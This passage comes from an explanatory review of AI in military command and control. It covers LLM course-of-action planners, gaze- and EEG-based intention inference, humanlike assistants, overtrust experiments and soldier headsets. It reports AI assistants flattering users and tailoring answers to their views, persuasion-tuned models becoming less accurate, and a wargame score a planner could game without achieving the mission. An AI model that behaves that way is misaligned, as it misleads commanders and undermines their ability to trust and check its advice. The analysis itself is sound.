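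COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because each unit received one command at the start and followed it to the end, whereas the expert and the trained programs could change their orders throughout. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

To treat every plan alike, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections each time instead of having a commander improvise them. The first ordered both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second reserved one bridge for the scout unit and sent the other ground units towards the enemy's artillery in two groups. Because people supplied these substantial tactical ideas, the higher scores are good evidence that a language model can incorporate a correction into a plan, but weaker evidence that it had worked out what the commander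 wanted before being corrected.

### C2-LLM

A more recent Chinese design applies the language model earlier in the process, to the raw reports. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes C2-LLM, which is built on a shared layer that gathers a headquarters' data and supplies it to many programs. The journal received the paper in November 2024, so the design is older than its publication date suggests.

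C2-LLM performs four tasks. It turns intelligence from several sources into event records with a standard format. It extracts facts as linked triples, such as (bridge, has load rating, 30 tonnes), and assembles them into a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. It drafts plans from that stored knowledge and from past cases. It also extracts target positions and troop deployments from text so that other software can draw them on a map.

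Qiu and colleagues compare C2-LLM with older methods for each job. Older map-drawing programs, for example, used elaborate hand-written rules to parse sentences. They find no older automatic method for drafting plans that copes with loosely structured problems, so staff officers have mostly written plans by hand. C2-LLM can quickly produce several drafts in a regular format. But Qiu and colleagues also list weaknesses, including invented facts, duplicate or contradictory entries in the knowledge graph, and plans of limited practicality.

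One of these faults can cause another. If the model invents a load rating for the bridge while processing reports, the mistake may enter the knowledge graph and then a plan, where it looks like any other stored fact. COA-GPT avoids part of the practicability problem by allowing only two commands, both of which the game can execute, but a plan limited to those commands can express very little. An order to a real supply column has to cover loading, spacing, halts and what to do with a broken-down truck.

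In one published example, C2-LLM answers a question about how many steps there are in reaching a command decision. It lists five, from analysing the enemy to carrying out the decision. A staff college might accept that answer, but the question tests only recall of doctrine. It is much harder to tell whether the system can turn a particular commander's aim in a specific situation into workable orders.

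### The letter of an order and its purpose

The table above gives the commander's goal as having every vehicle refuelled by 05:00. A language model could just as easily have recorded it as "deliver 20,000 litres to the company's position by 05:00", which sounds equivalent. Suppose the trucks are ready to leave at 00:30 and refuelling the company takes 75 minutes.

| Route | Fuel arrives | Company has full tanks | "Delivered by 05:00" | "Refuelled by 05:00" |
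|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 04:00 | 05:15 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Forest track | 03:30 | 04:45 | Succeeds | Succeeds, if the track bears the tankers |

If the goal were delivery, the software would sensibly choose the valley road, which is safer for heavy trucks and gets the fuel there an hour early. But the company would miss its dawn deadline because the fuel would still be in the tankers. With the correct goal, the staff can see that they must either start at least fifteen minutes earlier or risk using the track.

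The scoring rule for TigerClaw has a similar gap. It awards ten points for each unit that advances over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and deducts ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. It awards nothing for seizing the objective, which was the point of the mission. A force could score up to 160 points by getting all sixteen units across the river and stopping there. Losing one unit for each enemy unit destroyed leaves the score unchanged. Goecks and Waytowich used the score to judge plans and left it out of the model's prompt, but a planner that maximised it would have no reason to go on to seize the objective.

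The usual way to prevent misunderstanding is a briefing in which the subordinate reads the order back. McDowell and colleagues argue that armies developed habits such as repetition and rephrasing so that commanders and staff would understand one another under stress. They warn that efforts to introduce new technology often replace these habits.

A machine can also read an order back, but the software should compose the read-back from the planner's data, not from the text of the order. A language model can easily produce "fuel, water and spares tonight, full tanks at dawn" while the planner works towards the wrong goal. A useful read-back starts from the goal the planner has stored and the plan it has chosen: "Success means 20,000 litres at the company's position by 05:00. The tankers arrive at 04:00 by the valley road. The plan includes no time for refuelling." A commander who hears the last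 sentence will probably spot the mistake at once.

The read-back should also cover what the machine will do if the plan fails. The casualty vehicle's read-back would have exposed the gap in its order if it had included the sentence "If a detour goes over the limit and I cannot reach you, I will take it."

COA-GPT shows its plan as arrows on a map, so a commander can see at a glance if an aviation unit is heading for the wrong target. But the arrows can't show the planner's criteria for success or for acceptable losses.

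### Guessing from the eyes

The second kind of intention concerns much smaller matters. A pilot making a forced landing mainly needs the page that lists the nearest airfields. If the software detected that need, an adaptive interface could enlarge the page and hide the rest. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Human-Computer Interaction Behavior and Intention Prediction Model Based on Eye Movement Characteristics* to explain why they tried to infer a user's interest from her gaze.

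Liang and colleagues recruited eighteen male students at China's Air Force Engineering University and showed them a mock display with four areas: a radar search, a table, a set of icons and a menu. In each of five tasks, the students attended to one area or watched the whole screen. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. The team grouped the fixations in consecutive threes and recorded five measurements for each fixation: horizontal position, vertical position, duration, the length of the jump between fixations and pupil size. They trained a classifier on 300 of these groups and tested it on 200 others. It identified the task correctly for 180 of the 200, or 90 per cent.

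Accuracy was below 70 per cent with one fixation and about 85 per cent with two, but using more than three brought no clear improvement. Position mattered most, as the other measurements together reached only 57.9 per cent. The machine's most common mistake was to take attention to one area for attention to the whole screen, because someone watching the whole screen looks at every area in turn.

Random guessing among five tasks would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the result is well above chance. But the training and test data came from the same eighteen students, and a new user may look around a screen differently. The experimenters also told the students which area to attend to, and treated that area as their "intention". In real work, the hard part is often telling apart two intentions that would make a person look at the same place.

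Ge, Pan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Improving Intention Detection in Single-Trial Classification* that software that acts whenever someone looks at an object for long enough may issue commands that person never wanted. People also stare at a symbol when it puzzles them or when they are thinking about something else. Ge and colleagues therefore combine gaze with the brain's electrical response to events, which they record through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG).

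### When to act and when to ask

Software can rarely determine exactly what a user wants, so it works with probabilities. Suppose an officer is looking at the route display and might want one of three things. The software uses her last few minutes of work to give each a starting probability, or prior. Her gaze then settles on the bridge symbol. Past recordings show how often users look there when they want each of the three things, and these figures are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total of these products, 0.34, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

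| What she might want | Prior | Likelihood of this gaze | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare travel times | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Open the bridge report | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Change the departure time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The bridge report is now the best guess, but it would still be wrong almost half the time. A system that acts only when the probability is above 0.8 should therefore ask first, perhaps with a small button next to the symbol.

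The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a single threshold for the whole interface makes little sense. If asking the officer a question causes a loss of *A* and a wrong action causes a loss of *W*, then acting on a guess that is right with probability *p* has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)·*W*. If the officer would answer the question correctly, the software should act only when that is less than *A*, which means when *p* > 1 − *A*/*W*. A threshold of 0.8 suits an action whose failure is five times as bad as asking a question. An unwanted report is easy to close and might be only twice as bad, so the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the software could open the report straight away. If a mistaken change to the departure time is a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99.

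The calculation also goes wrong if the software counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the officer's look at the bridge consists of three fixations and the software treats each as independent. The probability that she wants the report climbs to 0.87, and the software acts without any new evidence. The classifier in Liang and colleagues' experiment avoids this mistake by treating three fixations as one pattern. A separate clue, such as hearing her say the word "bridge", would help. To lift the probability from 0.53 to 0.8, that clue would have to be about 3.6 times as likely when she wants the report as when she wants either of the other two things.

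### Combining eyes, brain and muscles

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for every possibility, even when a sensor has picked up nothing useful. Dempster-Shafer theory, another way to combine evidence, lets part of a sensor's weight go to "cannot tell" or to a group of possibilities. To combine two sensors, Dempster's rule pairs each claim from one with each claim from the other and multiplies their weights. It assigns each product to whatever the two claims have in common, or discards it if they contradict each other. It then scales up the remaining weights so that they total one.

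Suppose the eye tracker assigns a weight of 0.6 to the bridge report and 0.4 to "cannot tell", and the EEG assigns the same weights. The combined result is "cannot tell" only if both signals are "cannot tell", so its weight is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The bridge report receives the other 0.84, which is higher than the 0.6 from either signal alone because the two agree.

The same rule can give absurd answers when sensors disagree sharply, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1979. Suppose the gaze data give a weight of 0.9 to comparing times and 0.1 to changing the departure, while the EEG data give 0.9 to the report and 0.1 to changing the departure. The two sensors overlap only on changing the departure, which both rate as unlikely. The rule discards the other 99 per cent of the combined weight and gives a certainty of 100 per cent that the officer wants to change the departure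 time. A sensible program checks how much weight has been discarded and prompts her to say what she wants when the amount is large.

In an experiment with twenty people, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Human-computer interaction*, used Dempster-Shafer combination to merge two estimates of each person's intention, one from an EEG classifier and one from an eye-movement classifier. The merged estimate was more accurate than conventional methods that rely on one signal. They intend the method for adaptive displays in aircraft and weapon systems.

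Other designs use each signal for a different purpose. *Deep Neural Network-Based Modeling of Multimodal Human–Computer Interaction in Aircraft Cockpits* (2025) describes a model that uses eye movements to identify what a pilot is attending to and EEG to recognise what she intends. Sun, Wen and Wei (2018), in *Research on EEG and EOG Based Multiscale Recognition Method of Motor Imagery*, used EEG to detect that a person was imagining an arm movement, then added eye signals to work out which of three movements it was. Accuracy rose from 63.0 per cent with EEG alone to 91.4 per cent with both. They aimed to help paralysed patients train, and an officer at a planning screen might want many more than three things.

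Hao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Method for Human-machine Interaction Intention Recognition on Unmanned Platforms*, propose combining EEG with the electrical activity of muscles so that a squad member whose hands are busy could direct an unmanned vehicle without a controller. They note that operators in the rear still drive such vehicles remotely, which uses up manpower and makes it harder to coordinate with the squad. Huang, Wang and Jia combine EEG, eye movements and tactile feedback to infer a pilot's intentions because, they argue, each signal alone gives a low recognition rate.

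### Gestures and speech

Users gesture deliberately to tell the machine something. *Design and Implementation of Gesture Interaction for a Command and Control System* (Gao, Fu and Li, 2024) describes a system in which a sensor on the table monitors the user's hand. One part of the software recognises the hand's shape in an image, and another tracks how its joints move over time. The system merges the two results and sends the matching instruction to the display.

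In a test by Gao and colleagues, fifteen people with basic training made ten gestures three times each, with their non-dominant hand 5 to 10 centimetres above the table. The gestures swapped screens, switched tabs, scrolled tables and zoomed a map. The display responded correctly in 427 of 450 attempts, or 94.89 per cent. Most participants said they found gestures more natural and efficient than ordinary controls, but nobody did the same tasks with a mouse and keyboard for comparison.

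An accuracy of 94.89 per cent means that about one gesture in twenty fails. If failures are independent, a user has only about a 59 per cent chance of making ten gestures in a row without a failure. That rate is a nuisance when scrolling a table and would be unacceptable for sending orders. The figure also covers only deliberate gestures. Officers in a crowded command post wave their hands while they talk, and the trial did not measure how often the sensor would register those movements as commands.

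Speech is better suited to stating a goal, but people often don't name what they are pointing at. If an officer says "send the tankers that way" with her finger on the valley road, the software has to take the action from her words and the place from her gesture. It also has to match the two in time and decide what to do if she is looking at the forest track. Yan and colleagues find that current planning systems lack this ability to merge instructions.

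### Adapting the screen

An interface can also use information about the user to rearrange itself. In *Application of adaptive intelligent human-machine interaction in underwater command and control systems*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a module that generates the screen layout from the needs of the user and the task. They use principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related measurements to a few combined ones. They report that the adaptive interface simplified the process and shortened interaction time on a simulated underwater command platform.

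If the software changes the layout by itself, an officer who has learned to find the depth warning without thinking may lose a moment looking for it. Hiding information that seems irrelevant is riskier still, because a pilot reading about airfields may also need the fuel gauge.

In *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces* (*Scientific Reports*, January 2026), Qu, Chen and colleagues worked on the reverse problem of making drones' intentions easier for the operator to read. They designed displays for teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, then compared two groups on a simulated battlefield mission, one with a traditional interface and one with the new design. They recorded response time, accuracy, eye movements and EEG to evaluate the displays. The software did not use these recordings to guess what the operator wanted.

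The group with the new interface did better on situational awareness, efficiency and task performance. It also reported a lower workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt (p = 0.003). A difference that large would rarely arise by chance if the two designs were equally demanding, but the p-value does not measure how much easier the work became. Qu and colleagues suggest putting no more than three visual cues on a symbol, combining flicker with familiar colours to show some of the drones' intentions, and using icons instead of text to show the situation around a target.

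Qu and colleagues' simulated mission and the underwater platform trial were the closest to a commander's work. The gaze experiment used a mock screen that wasn't based on a real display, and the gesture trial tested basic navigation. None of the trials appears to have included serving officers. The most similar participants were the eighteen air force university students, the oldest of whom was twenty-two.

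## What changes when the machine speaks and acts like a staff officer?

A planning program can present three routes in a table, or it can describe them like a supply officer, with a name, a confident tone and answers to questions. Both versions may run on the same software and lack the same information, such as a report on a bridge. Anthropomorphic interaction makes the software easier to deal with, but it can also change what an officer believes about it.

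### The human traits, one by one

Designers can add human traits separately, and each has its own uses and risks.

| Trait | What it could do for an officer | False impression it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Lets him ask for something that no menu offers | That the software has understood him, because the reply is fluent |
| Voice | Works while his eyes and hands are busy | That a steady tone means a sure answer |
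| Name or face | Shows which of several systems he is dealing with | That he has the same adviser after an update replaces the model |
| Staff role | Fits the software into a procedure everyone knows | That it has made the checks a human in that post would make, and can answer for them |
| Personality | Gives it a predictable style, such as that of a critic who looks for faults | That a cautious manner means a cautious plan |
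| Apparent emotion | Draws attention to something urgent | That the machine has something to lose |

Natural language is probably the most useful of these. With a conversational program, the battalion commander could have asked which routes it had dropped. The answer is useful only if the program looks it up in the planner's records, because a language model can produce a plausible answer without checking them.

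A model trained on everyday prose may also blur distinctions between military terms. In American doctrine, for example, to seize a bridge is to take it by force, while to secure it is to protect it from the enemy. *Aiwu Large Model+* describes a Chinese system meant to handle such terms and take instructions through several channels. Cui, Gao and colleagues wrote the paper at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. Defense One (2025) lists a virtual assistant among the system's interfaces.

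Software is also always available, which a human commander with troops to lead cannot be. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads (2025) praises a "commander", apparently a digital stand-in, that will review plans and refine decisions at any hour. It may well help a staff officer prepare, but the real commander has not agreed to any of its guidance, and an officer who consults it every night could forget that.

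Giving a machine a staff role raises the question of responsibility. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) argue in *AI Command and Staff*, an article about wargames at the US Army War College, that good staff officers "own" a problem as if its outcome affected them personally. Software can do a supply officer's paperwork, but it will not worry about a column it sent down a bad road, and nobody can court-martial it. Similarly, the PLA's official newspaper regularly insists that only a human commander can bear the responsibility for war, according to War on the Rocks, an American site for defence commentary.

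People can trust a machine more when it appears to show emotion, even if it performs worse. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a robot made an obvious mistake and then reacted to it with a humanlike face and voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no mistake.

### The virtual commander

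In 2024 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chinese military scientists had built an AI commander with a personality and human flaws. According to Chen's article, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the AI was in a laboratory at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang, where it held supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA.

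The original paper is Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*. The journal issue is dated February 2025, but Chen says the paper became public in May 2024, presumably online. Jia and colleagues wanted to simulate whole campaigns without people in the loop, but existing simulations had no software that could make a commander's decisions. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a reworded repost of the newspaper story, says senior PLA commanders were too few and too busy to take part in many runs. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that the simulations would help the PLA examine possible conflicts over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

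The virtual commander's design follows naturalistic decision-making, a theory of how experienced people decide under pressure. A veteran recognises a situation as similar to one he has met before, recalls what worked and adopts it if it seems good enough. He rarely compares every option. The virtual commander likewise searches its memory for a similar case and builds a workable plan from it.

By default, the virtual commander has the temperament of a calm, experienced strategist who does not act on impulse, but researchers can adjust this. Casawi's account illustrates the possible range with two Chinese generals, Peng Dehuai, who took risks, and Lin Biao, who avoided them. The designers also limited the size of the knowledge base the commander uses to make decisions, to imitate human forgetting. When the knowledge base is full, the system discards some of its contents.

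These flaws are useful in a simulation. Suppose planners run an operation a hundred times under a bold commander and a hundred times under a cautious one, and it fails mostly under the cautious one. They have learned that the plan depends on the commander's character. A simulated commander who never hesitated or forgot anything would not have revealed that weakness.

The virtual commander's personality is a setting that changes its decisions, whereas a conversational assistant's is often only a manner of speaking. Switching the assistant from a bold tone to a cautious one might not change the route it recommends.

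The restriction Chen describes is a rule about which people may command. Under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA, and humans keep command at headquarters. Chen's headline calls the virtual commander "caged", which suggests it might escape, even though it is part of a simulation and has no real troops to direct.

It was probably not the first of its kind either. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes an American simulation in which one model assessed the situation and chose courses of action, and another biased those choices according to a commander's leadership style.

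Another reason for caution about the newspaper's account is that one of its previous stories was disputed. In January 2024 it reported, based on an earlier paper in the same journal, that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of the models, fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the paper contained no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model. The abstract by Jia and colleagues does confirm the basic design of the virtual commander, but it presents a framework and a set of models and reports no contest with human commanders.

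### Assistants for real staffs

American headquarters are getting AI assistants that do staff work but have no command authority. In August 2026 the US Department of War added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, for planning and logistics work that involves many documents. In June it had launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. Humans still select the targets. Both systems, described in War on the Rocks, resemble a staff officer, but in different ways. An officer can ask ChatGPT Mil a question much as she would ask a colleague, while Agent Network takes over part of a staff section's work, however it communicates. China may also be using a battalion assistant from the National University of Defense Technology, according to an unconfirmed report in CW Pakistan, *China Deploys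 Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

The same War on the Rocks article warns that officers may trust polished output that they did not produce and cannot easily check. An officer who drafts a plan herself remembers which parts were guesses, but guesses in a language model's text read the same as facts, so she can't easily tell them apart.

Something similar happened in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team on a staff course used Donovan, a Scale AI assistant that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first plan left out resource limits, but it looked sound and the team built on it. About thirty minutes into play, the players realised the plan was flawed. One of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call their evidence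 anecdotal, and it includes no comparison with a plainer display, so Donovan's conversational manner may have had little to do with what happened.

### How much does a humanlike form matter?

In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser and colleagues (2016) had participants take advice from a computer, an avatar or a human as the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers broke down less easily, especially when participants were more uncertain. When the advisers also behaved in humanlike ways to repair trust, most of the differences between them disappeared.

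Such resilience is welcome if errors are rare, because an officer who abandons an assistant after one bad route loses the ninety-five good ones that might have followed. But the advice in these experiments got steadily worse, as road reports can during a week of rain, and an officer should lose trust when that happens.

Holbrook and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which the advice was worthless from the start. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant identified it as enemy or ally, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. But it could not process the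 images, and it disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

The first experiment involved 135 undergraduates and a life-sized humanoid robot, which was either in the room or projected onto a screen. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. Participants almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much. The robot's physical presence had no detectable effect on their decisions.

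The second experiment compared three robots on screen, with 423 American adults taking part online.

| Robot | Manner | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Face, gestures and spoken replies to each choice | 67.9% |
| Talking device | A machine with cameras and the same spoken replies | 68.9% |
| Text device | The same machine, with its opinions in a text box | 65.1% |

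Speech that responded to the participant added about three or four percentage points. Adding a human face and body to the speech had no further effect. The humanoid's effect on the decision to fire was of borderline statistical significance, and the talking device had no clear effect on that decision.

This is good evidence that a plain text box does not protect people from bad advice, but weaker evidence that a humanlike manner hardly matters, because the three robots were similar. Even the text device explained the task aloud at the start, and participants rated it only slightly less humanlike than the humanoid, at 2.30 against 2.61 on a five-point scale. Comparing the humanoid with a silent symbol on a map might show a bigger difference.

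Participants' beliefs about the robot's ability seem to have mattered more than its form. Those who thought the robot more intelligent changed their minds more often, and participants in the second experiment rated its ability at the task well above their own. Participants were also more reluctant to change their minds after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies, so it was harder for the robot to talk them into a strike than out of one.

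### Agreement, confidence and persuasion

A language model can mislead through its manner even without a face or name. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five AI assistants of the time tended to adjust their answers to the user's views, sometimes making them less truthful. Training is part of the cause, because developers steer a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

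Newer models have the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received agreeable replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were in the right. They also trusted the agreeable model more and rated its answers higher, so users' ratings are a poor way to detect the problem.

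An assistant that agrees too readily gives a commander very little information. Suppose he is 60 per cent sure that the valley road is best and asks, "The valley road is best, isn't it?" Suppose also that the software would agree 95 per cent of the time if he is right and 80 per cent of the time if he is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" should raise his confidence to

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64

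If the commander had asked which road was best without revealing his preference, the software might have named the valley road 85 per cent of the time when that road was best and 20 per cent of the time when it was not. The same answer would then have justified 86 per cent confidence that the valley road was best. Human staff officers also flatter commanders, but a commander usually knows which ones do.

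An AI system can also agree with its user by not mentioning what the user has left out. In another War College exercise in July 2025, student strategists prepared an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposals omitted Taiwan, and Donovan did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about what lies outside their data, but one exercise with GPT-4o is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan might have brought it up if asked directly for missing regional factors. Donovan also did not simply echo the students, since its first recommendation was much more aggressive than their final policy.

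Overconfident wording also measurably affects how much people trust a model's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A staff officer may likewise find a page of reasons for taking the forest track more reassuring than a single line, even when the recommendation is no more likely to be right.

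A humanlike manner can help when the machine expresses doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, gave 404 people medical questions, some of them with answers from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. But expressions of doubt are useful only when the answer is doubtful, and officers would learn to ignore them if a model hedged everything.

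Persuasion goes further than agreement because it can change people's minds. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Their earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests how this works. Across nearly 77,000 participants and nineteen models, training and instructions that made a model more persuasive did so largely by getting it to pack in more information. They also made its claims less accurate.

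These experiments were about politics and charity. A fuel plan is easier to check than a political argument, and a commander has other advisers. Even so, if an army tuned a planning assistant to win its users' approval, the assistant could become more persuasive but wrong more often.

### Humanlike or plainly mechanical?

The main argument for a humanlike manner is that it saves effort. Officers already know how to question a subordinate, and a tired officer at three in the morning can ask for the excluded routes more easily than she can find them in a menu. People also take uncertainty into account when a machine expresses it in the first person. The argument for a mechanical manner is that it gives officers less reason to assume human judgment, since a table of routes doesn't suggest that anyone has thought about the drivers.

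But a mechanical manner can mislead too. Wilcox and Metcalf open with a fictional story in which an emotionless synthetic voice reports a threat with 98.7 per cent confidence and warns that each minute of delay adds 42 per cent to the risk. The officer on duty cannot check either figure before the countdown ends. Such precise figures can create as much false certainty as a confident tone. In the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people also gave up about two-thirds of the answers that the text device disagreed with.

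The evidence gives some support to a system that converses with officers but has few other human traits. Officers could ask questions in ordinary words and receive the plan as a map or table drawn from the planner's data, with a plain statement of what the software had not checked. The system could keep a staff role as a label for the work it does. Faces and displays of emotion may lead officers to trust the system more, but they add too little to justify that effect, except in training and simulation, where imitating a person can be the purpose.

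This judgement comes from experiments on other people doing other work. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with military personnel and realistic procedures, because their task did not resemble actual target identification. The War College players were on a military staff course, but nobody varied their assistant's manner. No published trial appears to have compared how many of the same planted errors serving officers catch when the same planner is presented as a named staff officer and as a plain display. It is also unknown whether a captain who would correct a machine called "supply clerk" would hesitate to contradict one called "chief of staff".

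## What do wearable computers and body sensors add?

Officers often have to question a planner or approve a detour while away from a desk. If a supply officer is riding with the fuel column, an AI assistant in the command post is little use to her unless a wearable computer can show her its map, play its voice and send her answer. Wearable systems can also measure her heart, eyes or brain and change what they do when she seems overloaded or tired. Armies have tested worn displays on soldiers in the field, but most of the evidence on measuring the wearer's condition comes from simulators.

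### Information away from the command post

A keyboard, mouse and monitor don't suit a commander on the move, who may need her hands for other things, according to a C4ISRNET article about an early US Army project. Army engineers tried speech, gestures and a helmet-mounted display instead. Soldiers wanted to choose their own spoken commands, so the engineers built a tool that let them change the wording.

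The engineers also wanted to draw symbols over the real landscape, which requires more accurate sensors than drawing them on a map. If a headset measures the direction its wearer is facing with an error of two degrees, the marker for a bridge 500 metres away appears about 17 metres to one side. An error that size hardly matters for a bridge, but it could put an enemy symbol on the wrong vehicle.

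Sound can carry information without covering anything the officer needs to see. DVIDS's *Army Aviators Take Flight with 3D Spatial Audio* (June 2026) describes two Black Hawk helicopters with headsets that make each radio channel seem to come from a different direction, whereas ordinary Army headsets play every channel together. One research pilot said the system helped him tell who was talking when he had four radios on. So far the evidence is the pilots' own reports.

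### IVAS and its successor

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was the US Army's most ambitious attempt to put such information in front of soldiers' eyes. Microsoft adapted it from its HoloLens goggles. Each soldier wore a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, a small computer, a data radio and three batteries. The display could show shared situation data and the view from the soldier's weapon sight. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

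In mid-2022 an infantry company at Fort Bragg carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also used both sets of equipment on three firing ranges. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the company performed its missions better with its usual equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches, eyestrain or neck strain. Of the soldiers who had discomfort, more than 80 per cent felt it in under three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

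Reliability was also poor. A version that soldiers tried in March 2022 had met the Army's requirement for the average time between system aborts, but results were worse in the later demonstration. The time between failures of essential functions had not improved over three versions.

The trial was small, with one company and three missions, and the soldiers presumably knew their old equipment much better. But the mission results, the shooting and the complaints all favored the old equipment. They are weaker evidence on whether a map in front of the eye helps a leader decide, because IVAS was also a night-vision device and a weapon sight, and many of the complaints were about those functions.

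Microsoft then developed a redesigned headset, IVAS 1.2. The Army tried out prototypes in 2024, but DOT&E notes that these events were not meant to reproduce operational conditions. A full operational assessment, which could have shown whether the redesign fixed the problems, was due in April 2025. That month the Army cancelled the assessment, approved the transfer of the contract to the defence company Anduril and gave up plans to field any version, according to a later edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*.

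The successor to IVAS is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). In September 2025 the Army chose Anduril and a startup, Rivet, to build prototypes. Rivet put its award at $195 million (Schere, 2025, *Army awards contracts to Anduril, Rivet for next iteration of IVAS*), and Anduril's was $159 million (Defence Industry Europe, *Anduril secures $159 million contract*). Elbit Systems of America received $120.5 million for SBMC in March 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*). The old IVAS contract, which Anduril now holds, covers the software that will link the headsets.

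Anduril bases its SBMC headset on EagleEye, a family of designs it unveiled in October 2025. Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army’s SBMC Program* describes versions that differ in armour and in whether they suit day or night use. The company's founder, Palmer Luckey, argues that a helicopter pilot, an infantryman and a logistician need different hardware.

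By August 2026, Rangers had tried Anduril's first design, a pair of light glasses with a bar of night sensors that folds down over them. Quay Barnett, who manages the work, said the company did not consider it right for night use. According to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), Anduril will deliver 170 prototypes of a second design with digital night vision, and testing should start in early 2027. Barnett said the Army might choose a winner and award a production contract in fiscal 2028.

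He also said that the display weighs about 110 grams and that some functions that once took 21 button presses now take two. These are company claims, and the weight excludes the separate computer and battery. Anduril was still waiting for permission to release the Rangers' comments.

Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, said in Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026) that the company had delivered 70 prototypes of its own glasses by October 2026. He wants soldiers eventually to direct AI agents through the glasses, for example by asking a drone in ordinary speech to circle a hill and send back video. Rivet has not reported a field demonstration of this.

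### The risk of distraction

A display in front of the eye is harder to ignore than a tablet in a pocket. Anduril's controller has a setting that clears the view, but the wearer must remember to use it before she needs to see past the symbols.

The nearest controlled evidence comes from desktop screens. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators performed four tasks at once while software sometimes took one over. In some sessions the display explained what the automation was doing and why. These explanations increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002) and made them worse at monitoring the system and understanding the situation.

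That result weighs against having machines explain themselves, but the tasks were short and repetitive. A commander choosing between two roads may have good reason to spend a minute on the explanation. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or in selected phases of a mission. The supply officer's glasses might show an arrow and the words "bridge report 31 days old" while the column is moving, then the full comparison of routes when it halts.

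### What a body can reveal

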